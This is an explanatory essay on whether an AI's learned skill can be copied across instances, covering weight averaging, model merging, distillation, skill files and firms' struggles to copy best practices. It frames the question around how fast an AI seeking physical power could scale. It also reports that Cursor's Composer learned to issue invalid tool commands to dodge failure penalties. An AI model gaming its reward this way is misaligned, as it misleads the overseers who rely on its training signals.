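# Instant copying of learned skill across AI instances, and its limits

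## What does the argument from copying say?

The argument from copying, made by some writers on AI risk, is that a lack of practical know-how would delay an advanced artificial intelligence while the first copy learned, but hardly at all after that. Each person has to learn a skill separately. A country that needs a thousand more surgeons has to put a thousand people through medical school and years of supervised operating, and training the first does little to shorten the training of the last. If a machine learned to perform surgery, its skill would be stored in a file, which its owner could copy to a thousand other machines about as fast as a network can move the data.

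Surgery is a popular example outside the research literature too. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, complained on a podcast that good doctors take very long to train. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted that by 2030 there would probably be more Optimus robots that are great surgeons than human surgeons on Earth. An expert quoted in The Independent's *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans* called him too optimistic, since robots would need years of comparative testing before they could work on people. That dispute is mainly about when the first competent robot surgeon will arrive, while the argument from copying is about every robot surgeon after the first.

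The argument from copying matters to people who study AI risk because it bears on how long people would have to respond to a system that tried to gain power in the physical world. Such a system would need to run laboratories, plants and vehicles, which takes skill that few manuals contain. If it had to spend years mastering each one, people would have years to respond. Kaj Sotala judged in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) that AI systems could plausibly become dominant within days or weeks. That would leave time for at most one round of learning on the job.

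### The terms

A *model* is a program that has learned from data, and its *weights* are the numbers that store what it learned in training. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, and a company can run many at once. An instance's *context* is the text, images or sensor readings it receives while it works, which guide what it does without changing its weights.

Writing with a model shows the difference between weights and context. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, describes drafting text with a model passage by passage in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). The model's first suggestions are bad, but later ones become good once its context includes his rewrites. That improvement is lost when the session ends because the weights never changed.

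*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot. Patel gives the example of teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils, each of whom makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes careful notes on what went wrong for the next pupil, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however much the teacher improves the notes. A surgeon's sense of how hard to pull on a stitch is also tacit knowledge.

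A *site* is a particular place where someone or something uses a skill, such as a hospital, factory, city or office. A thousand copied surgeons would be a thousand instances of one model. They would share the same weights, and therefore the same tacit knowledge, but each would work at its own site with its own patient's scans in its context.

### The argument in steps

1. A machine can learn practical skill, including the tacit part of it.
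2. Only one instance has to learn a given skill, and it has to do so only once.
3. Copying the weights of that instance is nearly free, and the copy is exact.
4. Know-how therefore delays an advanced AI once, for as long as the first learning takes, and does not delay it again at every place where it uses the skill.

Sotala draws on psychologists' studies of experts to explain why a machine could acquire know-how that people cannot put into words. On their account, an expert's skill consists largely of mental representations, which are learned patterns for recognising which cues matter in a situation and what to do about them. A firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows at once how to act. In an unfamiliar situation, he imagines the rescue, trying different places to attach a harness and checking whether each would put dangerous force on the person wearing it. People build up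 these patterns through practice with feedback. Machine-learning systems also learn from examples which features of their data to attend to, so a machine could acquire a skill without anyone writing it down first.

Learning a skill from practice depends on feedback. Sotala cites a 1992 comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which chess masters, test pilots and weather forecasters perform well while parole officers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts perform badly. An analyst may never find out whether a judgement was right, and so has little to learn from. Sotala assumes that human and machine expertise work in broadly the same way. His reason is that nobody has offered a serious alternative account. The case for machine know-how is therefore strongest where practice gives quick, clear feedback. Surgery fits that description fairly well, since Sotala's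 sources count medicine among the fields whose cues are reliable enough to learn from.

The idea that a skill can be learned once and copied freely is older than today's AI systems. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, compared producing a human worker with copying a digital one. A human takes nine months to gestate and then close to two or three decades to become productive, and raising an American child to 18 cost well over $200,000 at the time. A digital mind takes very little time to copy and costs only the hardware to run it. Sotala applied the same reasoning to single skills. Once one mind had mastered a skill, it could share it with all the others, provided the skill could be separated from the rest of the mind as a self-contained module. He also credited the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked out some consequences of copyable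 workers in 1994.

Copying is "nearly free" only for someone who already has the computers. Sotala roughly estimated that a mind that stole its hardware by hacking, with no more success than the best malware writers of the day, could run 12,000 copies. Estimates have grown since. In September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, published a paper on AI systems that automate AI research. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, they wrote that once such systems reach expert level, a single leading developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. Their claim was about research, much of which happens on computers, while the argument from copying makes the same sort of claim about work with tools and materials in particular places.

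AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a list from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) that includes copying. Bostrom wrote that software allows any number of faithful copies, whereas a human newborn remembers nothing of what its parents learned. He added that a billion copies of one program could synchronise their databases periodically, so that every copy knew whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. He cautioned that direct transfer of memories needs a common format, so it would not work between just any two machine minds.

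Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has done most to popularize this second idea. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he compared the copies of a model to 10,000 people among whom "whenever one person learnt something, everybody automatically knew it". In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he wrote of "thousands of identical digital agents" that study different data and share what they have learned by averaging their weight changes. He contrasted them with machines built more like brains, whose knowledge depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware. That knowledge is lost when the hardware fails, unless a younger machine has learned to mimic its outputs, which Hinton called "a slow and painful process".

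With this kind of pooling, the argument no longer depends on a single instance learning every skill. One instance can learn to stop a bleed while another learns to set a bone, and soon every instance can do both.

Patel's version explicitly includes tacit knowledge. His January 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines companies staffed entirely by AI systems that can do basically anything a human can. Google might then run a million AI software engineers, each as good as its most celebrated ones, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". Because the company would spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, it could afford to give them far deeper expertise than it would pay for in one employee. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together.

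Patel introduced all this as loose speculation and wrote that he was "25% sure" that it roughly described how such firms would work. That estimate covers more than copying, including a central AI that absorbs what every copy learns and manages the whole company in detail. He gave no number for the narrower claim that tacit knowledge survives copying. He also expected some know-how to stay scarce. He wrote that General Motors could hire or clone engineers as good as Tesla's and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving behind it.

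### Two objections

Even if all four steps look sound, they leave unstated the assumption that the skill the first instance learned is the skill the next site needs. Some simple algebra shows how much this assumption matters. Let *T* be the effort of learning a skill the first time and *s* the extra effort of adjusting it to one site, and suppose for simplicity that both are the same for people and machines. Staffing *n* sites with newly trained people then takes *n* × (*T* + *s*), while staffing them with copies takes *T* + *n* × *s*.

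The argument from copying assumes that *s* is close to zero, so the total effort is about *T* however many sites there are. If there are a thousand sites and *s* is one hundredth of *T*, people need 1,010 *T* and copies need 11 *T*. Copies still need only about one ninetieth of the effort, but ten of their eleven units go on local learning. The delay could be shorter, since a thousand instances could adjust to a thousand sites at the same time. It would then be *T* plus a single *s*, as long as no site had to wait for lessons from another.

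The **site objection** is that *s* is large, because what a system learned in one place is partly wrong in the next. Two hospitals may stock different instruments and see different patients, and an exact copy keeps its mistaken habits along with its good ones. Patel has moved partway towards this view. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he wrote that people underrate how much skill is specific to one company or laboratory, though he still expects later systems to learn such skills on the job and merge what they learn. A defender of copying can reply that the adjustment may be quick. Patel notes in the same essay that an AI with human-like learning ability could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes.

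A good test of the site objection would be to move a working operation to a second site, copying everything about it that anyone knows how to copy, and see how much rework it needs. Long and costly rework would support the objection, especially if the tenth site needed as much as the second. So would poor performance by a model at a site left out of its training, if it had trained on many others. Evidence against the objection would be an operation that ran smoothly from the first day, or adjustments that cost less at each new site. Launch dates alone are weak evidence either way, because permits, construction and wary customers can delay a site even when the machine already has all the skill it needs.

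One possible solution to these problems is to pool every site's lessons in one model, which should eventually know them all. The **long-tail objection** is that sharing cannot supply a lesson that no machine has yet had occasion to learn. Practical work contains very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter, such as an oddly placed artery or a mattress lying on a motorway. A larger fleet of machines meets more of these situations, but may still not meet them all.

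In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel asks nearly the same question about AI consultants. He suggests that each of the first thousand would learn a great deal on the job and each of the next thousand less, and he wonders whether the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He raises this as a reason to doubt that the company with the most agents would pull far ahead of its competitors, but it also matters for copying. If the millionth instance meets nothing new, pooled learning is almost complete early and know-how soon stops being a constraint. If it still meets new things that matter, know-how remains a constraint long after the first copies are deployed.

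One reader argued in a comment below the essay that a group of AI copies might get good at a job sooner than a person, even if it needed a thousand times more data, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting that data. The reader made an exception for winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

A test of the long-tail objection would measure how quickly new kinds of situation become rarer as the pooled data grows. The objection is stronger if serious surprises keep appearing even after ten times the experience, and weaker if they soon stop. The test would also need to measure how well the machine handles these surprises, because it may deal correctly with something it has never met. Most drivers who come upon a mattress on the motorway for the first time steer round it, and a model that had learned enough from ordinary obstacles might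 do the same.

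## What is copied when an AI is copied, and how do copies pool what they learn?

Copying a finished model is exact and fast, but combining what several copies have learned separately is much harder. The argument from copying depends on both operations when different instances learn different skills.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At four bits each, the precision DeepSeek uses for most of them, the weights would take up about 0.8 terabytes, and sending them over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take about a minute. Copying all the weights also copies the model's tacit knowledge, so nobody needs to find out which weights hold it.

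A working agent, however, depends on its *harness* as well as its weights. The harness is the software that supplies its instructions, tools and files. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in different harnesses on 87 work tasks. Given the same reference files, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of the tasks in one harness and 53.1% in another. Copying only the weights leaves behind both the harness and whatever is in the instance's context.

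### Averaging during training

Suppose that *N* instances start with the same weights, *w*. Instance *i* works through its own data and computes Δ*ᵢ*, a small change to the weights that would reduce its errors. The instances then average their changes, and all of them apply the result:

*w*(new) = *w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₙ*) / *N*

The instances are still identical after this step, so they can repeat it indefinitely. If each handles the same amount of data and takes one plain training step at a time, the result is the same as if a single machine had trained on all the data. Hinton means this kind of sharing. The machines share how each experience changes the weights, but not the experience itself. If only one instance in a thousand has trained on an example, the example's effect enters the average at a thousandth of its strength, and it builds up only if that instance keeps training on the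 same example.

*Federated averaging* reduces the traffic. Each site trains its own copy for many steps on data that stay on site, then sends back only the changed weights. A central server averages them, usually in proportion to each site's share of the data. If site *k* has *nₖ* of the *n* examples and ends with weights *wₖ*, the new shared weights are the sum of (*nₖ*/*n*) × *wₖ* over all the sites. This protects private records, but whoever runs the server cannot inspect those records to find out why two sites' weights differ. A small site with unusual conditions also has little effect on the average.

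Both methods have trouble when the right behavior differs between sites. Suppose a toy driving model has a single weight, *b*, that sets the car's position on the road, where −1 is the left side, 0 the middle and +1 the right. Two copies start at 0. One trains in London and learns −1, and the other trains in Paris and learns +1. Their average is 0, so the combined model drives down the middle of the road in both cities. Further rounds do not help, because training in London and Paris moves the weight in opposite directions every time.

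The solution is to give the model an input, *c*, that equals −1 in London and +1 in Paris. A second weight, *w*, multiplies this input, so the car's position is *b* + *w* × *c*. Both weights start at 0, and training spreads each correction equally between them. The London copy ends with *b* = −½ and *w* = ½, which puts the car at −1 when *c* is −1. The Paris copy ends with *b* = ½ and *w* = ½. Averaging the copies cancels *b* to 0 but leaves *w* at ½, because both copies learned the same response to *c*. The averaged model puts the car on the correct side in each city, but too close to the centre. A second round of training and averaging raises *w* to ¾ and a third raises it to ⅞, moving the car closer to the correct position.

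The copies have to be trained with the label, because two copies that never learned to use it would still average to 0. Someone also has to know which difference between the sites matters, unless the model has an input that shows it, such as camera images of the road markings.

### Merging models that trained apart

Developers can also leave the averaging until each model has finished its own training. They start from one base model, train several specialists from it, and add a scaled average of the specialists' changes back to the base:

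*θ*(merged) = *θ*(base) + *λ* × (*τ*₁ + *τ*₂ + … + *τₖ*) / *K*

Here *θ* is a model's weights, each *τ* is one specialist's weights minus the base model's, *K* is the number of specialists, and *λ* scales the average of the *τ*s. The merge needs no further training and very little computation.

Merging can also fail badly. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist that shared a base model of about 7 billion weights. On a test of school-level word problems, the specialists scored 84.4% and 81.8%, but the merged model scored only 22.0%. On a programming test, the specialists scored 34.1% and 59.8%, and the merged model scored 13.4%.

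This is usually called *interference*. Lee and colleagues measure it at each weight as the variance of the specialists' changes, which is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. In the one-weight driving example, the changes are −1 and +1, so the mean of the squares is 1, the square of the mean is 0, and averaging removes everything that either copy learned. Interference also arises when the changes don't conflict. If only one of five specialists changes a weight, averaging cuts that change to a fifth. Counts of opposing changes were misleading for predicting which merges would fail, so the left–right example shows only part of the problem.

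Of the 22 merges in the main experiments, 15 were harmless and 7 performed far worse than the base model. More training raised the risk. When Lee and colleagues trained one specialist on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts, their warning score for the pair rose roughly with the square root of the amount of training. Harder training then improved each specialist in its own domain but ruined the merge. If the same holds for copies at different sites, the copies with the most local skill will be the hardest to average. A repair that discards the smaller averaged changes brought the mathematics-and-coding merge back to 81.4% on the word problems, but it reached only 30.2% on a harder mathematics test, compared with the specialist's 53.6%.

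Merging models may add little even when it succeeds. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested six merging methods on four small language models, with 12 publicly available specialists for each. Only the oldest and simplest method, which adds up the specialists' changes, reliably outperformed the base model and every specialist, and the gain was generally below 1%.

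Merging can work better when developers prepare the specialists first. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) reports merges of five specialists that had been trained to reduce interference. With the specialists' own scores set at 100, the best merged models averaged 102.9 and 104.6. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that merged models keep skills most consistently when the original models are similar in size and their tasks are related. Models from two sites that do the same job should therefore be easier to merge than a mathematics model and a coding model, unless the sites need opposite actions in situations that look alike to the models.

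### Teaching one model from many

Several developers now rely on *distillation*, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of teacher models. The simplest version trains the student on records of the teachers' work. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that these records do not cover the situations the student gets into through its own errors, so it never learns to recover from them.

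In *on-policy distillation*, the student attempts each task itself. At every step of its answer, the relevant teacher supplies its probability for each possible next word, and the student moves its own probabilities closer to the teacher's. DeepSeek minimises the sum of *wᵢ* × *D*(student, teacher *i*), where *D* measures how far the student's probabilities are from a teacher's and *wᵢ* is that teacher's importance. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for its released models, partly to avoid the losses that come with merging weights. Solar Open 2 combines twelve specialists.

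*MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes using a label on each practice task to select which teacher responds. In the driving example, London streets would go to the London teacher and Paris streets to the Paris one. The student learns the teachers' behaviour on the tasks it practises, but it can miss any behaviour those tasks don't require.

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of combining six specialists that had moved far from their common starting model. It measured the share of the specialists' average improvement that the combined model kept.

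| Method | Improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Training on the specialists' correct answers | 10.7% |
| Plain weight averaging | 24.1% |
| Basic on-policy distillation | 30.0% |
| Best weight-merging method | 42.3% |
| Full recipe | 97.0% |

The full recipe begins with the plain average of the starting model and all six specialists. The student then practises mainly on tasks that a specialist solves and the starting model does not, with equal weight given to every specialist. A frozen copy of the averaged model acts as an extra teacher to keep the student from drifting too far. The basic version, which lacked these precautions, lowered the student's score on multi-step business tasks from 72.9 points to 69.3.

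Pooling almost everything is therefore possible, at least for six specialists whose average lead was under four points. But pooling requires a training run, whereas copying requires only a file transfer. The main stage of training alone used about 42,000 tasks, in 164 rounds of 256 new tasks each.

### Learning at one site after another

A developer could avoid merging by training a single model at each site in turn, but the model may then *forget* what it learned at earlier sites. The one-weight car keeps only what it learned in the last city. If it learns −1 in London and then trains in Paris, it ends at +1.

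*Continual learning* aims to let a system keep learning from experience without such losses. The system can practise old examples alongside new ones, limit changes to weights that earlier skills depend on, or keep a small set of extra weights for each site. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The machines produce too much sensor data for manufacturers to store it all and retrain from scratch. Continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. One shared model can evidently serve many related settings well, though skill at predicting when a machine needs maintenance is easier to share than skill at running it.

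Some commercial products already retrain shared weights on their users' experience. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor releases new versions of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens, or word fragments, from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards and penalties, adjusts the weights, and tests the new version before releasing it. In a trial with users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. For an earlier model that suggests code as a programmer types, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the next batch of data. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

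Cursor avoids merging by gathering everyone's data before it trains one model. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions for particular organisations, whose coding habits differ from the average. Cursor would then face the merging problem again if it wanted to share what each version learned with all the others. Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, concedes that merging separately trained weights back into a main model may be harder than updating one customer's copy, but expects developers to solve this eventually.

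### Sharing notes instead of weights

Agents can also write down what they learn and share it. A *skill file* is a folder of instructions, often with scripts and examples, that an agent reads when a task calls for it. Skill files leave the model's weights unchanged, so they cannot cause forgetting. Different models can use the same files, and people can read and correct them.

Files written by experts help agents considerably. In the *SkillsBench* tests, they raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness. Gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 percentage points, and smallest in mathematics and operations research, at 9.7. When Li and colleagues had agents write their own files before attempting the tasks, three leading combinations scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no files. Some agents never opened the files they had written,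 and some files contained errors stated with confidence. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) found a similar gap on finance tasks, where expert files raised the mean score from 0.366 to 0.528 and self-written files raised it only to 0.371. The expert files helped most where they contained working calculation programs.

Those agents were writing down what they already knew, so they had no new experience to pass on. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested files based on practice. Agents working for eight simulated users shared records of their sessions for six days. Each night another agent studied the records and proposed edits to the files, and the system kept an edit only if the new version did better than the current one in a trial. Success on search tasks rose from 22.7% to 34.6%, and on creative tasks from 11.6% to 21.8%. Most of the improvement came early, and the system rejected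 most later proposals.

The useful edits were mundane, such as checking that a file exists before opening it. In a separate small test, one round of edits raised the score for saving a report from 28.3% to 100%, because the agents had lacked the correct procedure. The score for a task that involved interpreting deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%. The users' agents also practised on the same benchmark that supplied the scores, so the results are little evidence of how well the files would work elsewhere. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites earlier tests on software projects in which skill files brought limited gains and sometimes worsened results by conflicting with the project.

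Other researchers are working on combining many agents' lessons in one set of files. The method in *Trace2Skill* (2026) drafts a correction from each agent's record, then merges the corrections into one portable file. *FederatedSkill* (2026) applies the federated idea by having users send in edits to their files while keeping the underlying records private.

Writing down a skill loses mostly the tacit part. In his 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel reports that the coding agent Claude Code often undid a hard-won improvement after summarizing a long session, because the summary left out the reason for the change. He expects the problem to be worse outside software, where less of the work is text.

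### How many lessons are in a trillion bits?

Hinton's argument that digital minds are superior depends on how much they can share. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their weights, vastly more than people exchange by talking.

But a trillion bits is the size of the message, which depends on the model rather than on what it has learned. A copy that has studied one page sends as many numbers as a copy that has studied a library. If two copies study the same page from the same starting point, their changes are identical and neither learns anything from the other. Large amounts of data can also yield small gains. In Cursor's figures, cycles that each drew on billions of tokens produced improvements of a few per cent.

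Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, has objected that the advantage Hinton describes depends on how much a system learns from each experience. Suppose a machine needs 1,000 experiences to learn what a person learns from one. Then 1,000 copies that pool their lessons perfectly learn only as fast as a single person, even if their experiences are all different.

One reply is that the shortfall is a matter of degree and is shrinking. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued this in a comment on Patel's essay, though he wasn't responding to Huszár. He thought people learn on the job mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which machines can also do. In his view, machines were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but were improving at both. He also expected them to make up much of the difference by learning from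 far more data than any person sees.

That reply is persuasive for work that many copies can do at once, such as fixing software, but weaker in cases like war, where extra copies cannot gather more experience.

### Shared faults

Exact copies share their mistakes as well as their skills, and even models that are not copies tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. For two closely related models from Meta, the figure was 97%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies built them.

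*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Some of the answers may have leaked into the models' training data, so the exact figures are less certain.

Shared errors make one model a poor check on another. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, the graders overrated the less accurate ones because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. Shared errors also make an applicant rejected by one model more likely to be rejected by others. In a simulation of 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, independent random choices would have left about 0.3% of applicants without any interview. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly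 chosen language model, about 20% got no interview.

Pooled learning can also introduce new faults. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid commands as failures. A bad habit in shared weights can reach every user with the next release, but so can its correction.

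## Why do firms struggle to copy their own best practices?

Companies were trying to copy skill from one site to another long before anyone could copy an AI model, and they have often struggled. One sign is the wide gap in *productivity*, or output from a given quantity of inputs, between plants that make similar things. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, compared American manufacturing plants within narrowly defined industries. In the average industry, the plant at the 90th percentile produced 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. He also cites research that found ratios above five to one in China and India. A plant typically keeps 60% to 80% of its lead or lag from one year to the next.

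Productivity gaps between American plants in the same industry have not closed since 1987. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024), in the average manufacturing industry, the plant at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work in 2021 as the plant at the 25th, up from about 2.3 times in 1987. Some of this difference comes from machinery, which reduces the hours of work a plant needs. Counting all inputs lowers the 2021 ratio to about 1.7.

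Rival companies have good reasons to hide their methods from each other, so comparisons within one company are more revealing. In *What Drives Differences in Management?*, Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2017) describe an earlier study of 40 units in the food division of a large American corporation, where the best unit was twice as productive as the worst. They also surveyed about 32,000 American plants on how they monitored production, set targets and rewarded staff. About 40% of the variation in these practices was between plants of the same firm.

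Not all of these gaps reflect skill that a weaker plant could copy. Bloom and colleagues cite estimates that about half of the measured variation in productivity is error, and differences in management practices accounted for only about 18% of the productivity spread in their own data. Larger firms also had more varied practices, mostly because they operated in more places and industries, which may call for different methods. But closing even a fraction of a twofold gap would be worth a lot of money to the owner, who could order the best plant to teach the others.

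### Szulanski's study of 122 transfers

When a good practice fails to spread, managers usually blame people's motives, such as jealousy between divisions or staff rejecting anything they did not invent. Szulanski (1996) tested this explanation against several others in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, where *stickiness* means the difficulty of transferring a practice within a firm.

Szulanski studied 122 transfers of 38 practices in eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. The practices ranged from software development procedures to cost accounting methods. He asked the companies to choose practices that depended on many people working together, and to favour transfers that had run into difficulty. For each transfer, he sent one questionnaire to the unit that already had the practice (the source), one to the unit adopting it (the recipient) and one to a third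 party. He received 271 replies.

Eight questions measured the outcome: whether the transfer ran late, cost more than planned or disappointed the recipient. Another 42 covered problems at four stages, from the search for a better practice to its routine use at the new site. For example, one question was whether the recipient had caused further problems by altering the practice.

Szulanski then measured nine possible barriers. One was the recipient's lack of *absorptive capacity*, the ability to recognise, take in and apply new knowledge, which depends largely on what the recipient already knows. Another was an *arduous relationship*, in which the two units are distant and find it hard to communicate.

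A third barrier was *causal ambiguity*, or not knowing which features of a practice make it work. Suppose one warehouse packs orders with far fewer mistakes than the firm's other warehouses. Its managers credit their checklist, but the real reason is that the packing benches face the supervisor's desk. Another warehouse could adopt the checklist perfectly and gain nothing. To assess this barrier, Szulanski asked whether people had a precise list of the skills and resources the practice needed, knew how these worked together, and could explain failures afterwards.

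To compare the barriers, he used *canonical correlation*, which assigns weights to the barriers and to the measures of stickiness so that the two weighted totals match as closely as possible. The totals had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. The barriers with the largest positive weights contributed most to difficulty.

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.53 |
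| Causal ambiguity | 0.34 |
| Arduous relationship | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Organisation gives transfers little support | 0.10 |
| Practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| Recipient does not see source as reliable | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient is poor at retaining new practices | −0.25 |

The three largest weights all concern knowledge, and those for motivation are much smaller. Szulanski concluded that organisations may fail to use what they know more because they do not know how to learn it than because they do not want to.

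The ranking of the top three barriers is more trustworthy than the correlation of 0.87. The same people rated both the barriers and the difficulties, and some of the questions overlapped. One question about early difficulties asked whether the source could easily explain its superior results, which is nearly the same as asking about causal ambiguity. Another asked whether the source was reluctant to share, which should have increased the weight of the source's motivation, yet that weight was the smallest. Only 87 replies were complete enough for the main analysis. When Szulanski left out the questions about outcomes, he could use 142, and the same three barriers ranked highest. His sample included few abandoned transfers, so he may have missed the worst cases.

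The study is less informative about the site objection because none of the nine barriers directly measures how much two sites differ. Szulanski included only one question about such differences, which asked whether the recipient's environment had turned out to be different and forced unforeseen changes. But he noted that causal ambiguity can come from poorly understood features of the new site as well as from the practice itself.

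### Copying the whole template

If nobody knows which features of a practice matter, a firm can try to copy them all. Szulanski and the economist Sidney Winter developed this idea in *Replication as Strategy* (2001), a paper about chains such as McDonald's. Foss explains in *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (2009) that they divided the process into two stages. The firm first works out a *template*, an example that approximates the full and correct list of the features worth copying and the places where they would work. Szulanski and Winter called this list the Arrow core, after the economist Kenneth Arrow. The firm then freezes the template and copies it on a large scale.

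A working shop is useful as a template because it contains details that nobody has put in the manual. Baden-Fuller and Winter, in *Replicating Organizational Knowledge*, contrast copying a template with teaching by principles. A teacher who uses a template tells the learner to copy exactly, "but don't ask me why", while one who teaches principles explains why a method works and lets the learner make it work in their own way.

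Exact copying also makes faults easier to find. If the second warehouse has copied everything and still makes more mistakes, its managers can look for whatever differs from the first. If they have also made ten improvements of their own, any of the ten could be the cause. D'Adderio (2014) describes this use of the template for guidance and diagnosis. It also describes the tension this creates, because a new location brings threats and opportunities that the original did not have. Intel adopted a strict version of the advice for its chip factories under the name "Copy Exactly".

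Evidence from franchises and multinational companies mostly supports copying a practice accurately before adapting it. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, 2012) followed a large sample of franchise outlets over time and linked inaccurate copying to failure. Financial trouble could partly explain the inaccurate copying, because an owner whose outlet is losing money has more reason to try something different.

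In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski analysed 122 transfers of best practice and found that adapting a practice made it significantly harder to transfer to another country, the opposite of what they expected. They measured difficulty during the transfer, so an adapted practice could still perform better years later. Managers may also adapt a practice because the transfer is already going badly.

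There is less evidence for adapting first. In *Redesigning routines for replication*, Gupta, Hoopes and Knott discuss the view that a firm should redesign its practice before entering a completely new setting, but the redesign they studied failed. The furniture retailer IKEA departed from the two-stage advice more successfully. Foss describes how it kept exploring new ways of working while it copied its stores. Cursor does something similar when it updates a coding model every few hours while customers are using it.

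Even outlets with the same template learn separately. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) uses a year and a half of weekly data from 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, all franchises of one corporation but owned by ten different franchisees. The cost of making each pizza fell significantly as the stores gained experience. Stores benefited from what others with the same owner had learned, but not from what stores with different owners had learned. The knowledge also faded quickly, so a store that stopped gaining experience would soon lose much of its advantage.

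The stores kept learning after they had the template, so it evidently left out useful lessons. Those lessons were general enough to help other stores in the same region, which counts against the strongest version of the site objection. But they did not spread between stores with different owners, even though the stores sold the same food under the same brand.

### Would identical AI instances remove the barriers?

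In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that companies meet only two of the three requirements for evolution. They vary, and the weak ones go bankrupt, but they cannot make copies of themselves. When a company spins off a division, the new firm may have none of the qualities that made the parent successful. Branwen argues that if companies could replicate, the descendants of one superb firm would by now have taken over every industry. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* similarly argues that much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, who cannot be copied.

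In his 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel builds on Branwen's argument. He writes that human firms cannot clone their culture or institutional knowledge because they are made of people, whereas firms made of AI systems can. Nobody can put Elon Musk in charge of each of a hundred new hardware companies, but copies of an AI Musk could design a car company's batteries and also work as mechanics at its dealerships.

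The largest barrier on Szulanski's list, weak absorptive capacity, would mostly disappear between identical AI instances. A new unit struggles to adopt a practice when it lacks the skills the practice requires, but a copy has every skill the original had. The barrier would remain where the practice also depends on people or other software at the new site, because copying a model does not train them.

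An arduous relationship would also matter much less. Passing on tacit knowledge takes many conversations, which go badly if the people involved are far apart or dislike each other, whereas copying weights requires no conversation. But the pizza stores suggest that separate ownership could still limit sharing. Two companies that rent the same model would start with the same general skill, but either might refuse to share what its instances learned afterwards. Patel's firm avoids this because it owns all its copies.

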